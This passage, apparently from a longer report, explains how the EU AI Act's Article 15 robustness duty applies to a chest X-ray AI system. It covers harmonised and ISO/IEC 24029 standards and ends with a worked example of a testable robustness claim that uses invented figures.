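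The regulation also lets the Commission limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 for regulated products when the law for that sector gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Medical-device law might then replace part of the robustness duty for the X-ray system. But it will be hard to judge whether the protection is equal, because Article 15 doesn't set a level to compare it with.

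A system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This doesn't extend to the article's robustness requirements, so the provider would still need evidence of how the system performs with new scanners and poor images.

### Harmonised standards

The European Commission first asks the European standards bodies for a standard. For the AI Act, a joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. The Commission checks each finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard are then presumed to comply, so, as the Commission explains, an authority has to prove that a provider broke the law.

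The Commission requested standards in ten areas, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. The original deadline was April 2025. The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

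EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. It can help ensure that someone plans the robustness tests and keeps the results. But it doesn't set a level of robustness, and following it doesn't create a presumption that the X-ray system meets Article 15.

The most relevant standards are still drafts, which carry the prefix "prEN". The cybersecurity draft is prEN 18282. A second draft, prEN 18229-2, was meant to cover both accuracy and robustness, but the committee appears to have moved robustness to a separate Part 5. A separate part could cover robustness in more detail but might take longer to finish.

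Without a harmonised standard on robustness, manufacturers face legal uncertainty and may also need an outside assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid this assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, a manufacturer of a high-risk product can use this option only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all of the Act's technical requirements for the system, including robustness.

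Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work on standards. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to standards, so a hospital or patient may be unable to read the definition of robustness that a provider relies on. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

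### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of ways to assess robustness, and Part 2 describes formal methods. A planned Part 3 should cover attacks and distribution shift. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in late 2025, the European standards bodies had adopted only Part 1. European adoption alone doesn't create a presumption of compliance, because the Commission also has to cite the document.

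Part 1 distinguishes three kinds of method.

| Method | How it works | X-ray example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Compares performance on altered inputs with performance on an unaltered reference set | Measuring the detection rate on each machine | Covers only the kinds of change in the test |
| Formal | Proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a region | Proving that no pixel change below 1% removes a particular flag | Needs restrictive assumptions |
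| Empirical | Relies on experiments, observation and expert judgement | Having radiologists look for patterns in a month of missed nodules | Depends on the experts and the cases they see |

The right test method depends on the claim. Statistics are needed to test whether performance drops by at most three percentage points on a new machine, because that claim concerns a rate across many patients. A formal proof is needed to guarantee that no small pixel change can remove a flag. Expert review is better at finding problems that nobody thought to test for, but it can't establish a rate by itself.

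The series also does not cover other kinds of AI. A bank that assesses loans with a decision tree would need different guidance, even though Article 15 applies to its system in the same way.

### General or specific standards

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards can't give providers enough guidance, because the relevant tests depend on a system's use, data and type of model. They compare two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images.

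| | Kidney-cancer classifier | Tuberculosis classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | The same hospital, and the NIH in the United States |
| Changes tested | Six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | The move from Chinese to American patients |
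| Measure | Area under the curve before and after, and the attacks' success rate | Area under the curve before and after |

Both systems use the same broad type of model to look for disease, but the researchers tested them in different ways. Either test, applied to either system, would satisfy a standard that required only "robustness testing".

The comparison is less convincing as evidence that the two systems need different tests. The kidney-cancer classifier also moved from one source of data to another, so a distribution shift could affect it too, and someone could also tamper with a chest X-ray. The tests may differ mainly because the two research teams were asking different questions. If so, a general standard could reasonably require both kinds of test for both systems.

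The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general requirements, with rules for particular sectors only when strictly necessary. General standards are easier to write and maintain, and a company that sells to both hospitals and banks doesn't have to learn two unrelated sets of terms. But the centre also wants the standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one text can be both general and prescriptive enough. They point out that the Commission was more flexible in its own request to the standards bodies, where it allowed specifications for particular sectors and asked for at least a range of technical options.

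Tamponi and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. General standards would set common terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the likely perturbations and suitable tests. The standards bodies would also keep an online collection of recommended methods, to which providers could contribute. This would help with the slow pace of standardisation, but providers have an incentive to suggest tests that their products pass. Under the proposal, contributions would be for information only until the standards bodies had reviewed them.

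This combination seems better than either extreme. A general standard could require every provider to state its target, modifier, domain and tolerance. A standard for chest X-rays could then set the minimum list of machines and the largest acceptable loss. The law has moved slightly in this direction since Tamponi and colleagues wrote. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the law for their type of product at the same time.

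### A sample claim for the X-ray system

A provider with no robustness standard to follow can still make a claim that others can check. In this example, which uses invented figures, a system for frontal chest X-rays of adults caught 80% of visible nodules in the original test.

| | Change of machine | Attack | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of visible nodules flagged, and share of X-rays without a nodule flagged | Share of visible nodules flagged | Flags that change between runs |
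| Perturbations | Four named machine models | Changes of up to 1% of the brightness range per pixel | Twenty runs of one software version on two named types of chip |
| Threshold | At least 77% of nodules, and at most 12% of X-rays without one, on each machine | At least 70% of nodules | At most one changed flag per 1,000 images |
| Evidence required | On each machine, at least 1,572 of 2,000 nodules flagged, and at most 215 of 2,000 X-rays without one | At least 725 of 1,000 nodules still flagged after an outside team's attacks | A fixed batch of 1,000 images, 200 of them with scores near the threshold for a flag |

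The limit on false alarms is necessary because a system that flagged every X-ray would never miss a nodule. Before anyone saw the system's answers, radiologists would also have to agree on which nodules were visible. Otherwise, the provider could dismiss a missed nodule as too faint to count.

The detection rate measured in testing has to exceed the 77% threshold because a system can score above its true rate by chance. If the true rate on a machine were just under 77%, the system would have nearly a 5% chance of catching 1,572 or more of the 2,000 nodules. A system with a true rate of 80% would pass on any one machine about 94% of the time, and on all four about 80% of the time.

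Smaller tests are much less useful. With 100 nodules from a machine, the system would have to catch at least 85 to give the same confidence, and a system with a true detection rate of 80% would reach that mark only 13% of the time. But 8,000 visible nodules are a lot to collect. If the provider allowed a loss of five points instead of three, about 750 nodules per machine would be enough. The tolerance may reflect the provider's testing budget as well as patients' needs, so the provider should explain how it chose it.

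Suppose the system catches 1,540 of the 2,000 nodules on the fourth machine. That is exactly 77%, but the true rate could easily be lower, so the claim fails. The provider could improve the system, collect more evidence, or exclude the machine from the intended use. If it excludes the machine, the software should also reject its images, since a hospital that owns one might submit them anyway.

The evidence about attacks is the least certain, because a better attack may appear later. The outside team should therefore know about every defence, and the provider should report how long the team worked and what it knew about the model.

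A system that meets every threshold might still not comply with Article 15, because the provider would also have to show that the thresholds are appropriate for finding possible cancers. What counts as appropriate can change. If competing systems lose only one point on the same machines, a regulator could reasonably ask why this one should be allowed to lose three.

The claim also covers only the version the provider tested. After an update, the provider should repeat the tests, starting with the fixed batch because it takes little effort to run. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. A good plan for the X-ray system would compare its flags with later diagnoses, separately for each machine, and specify the detection rate at which the provider must warn hospitals.
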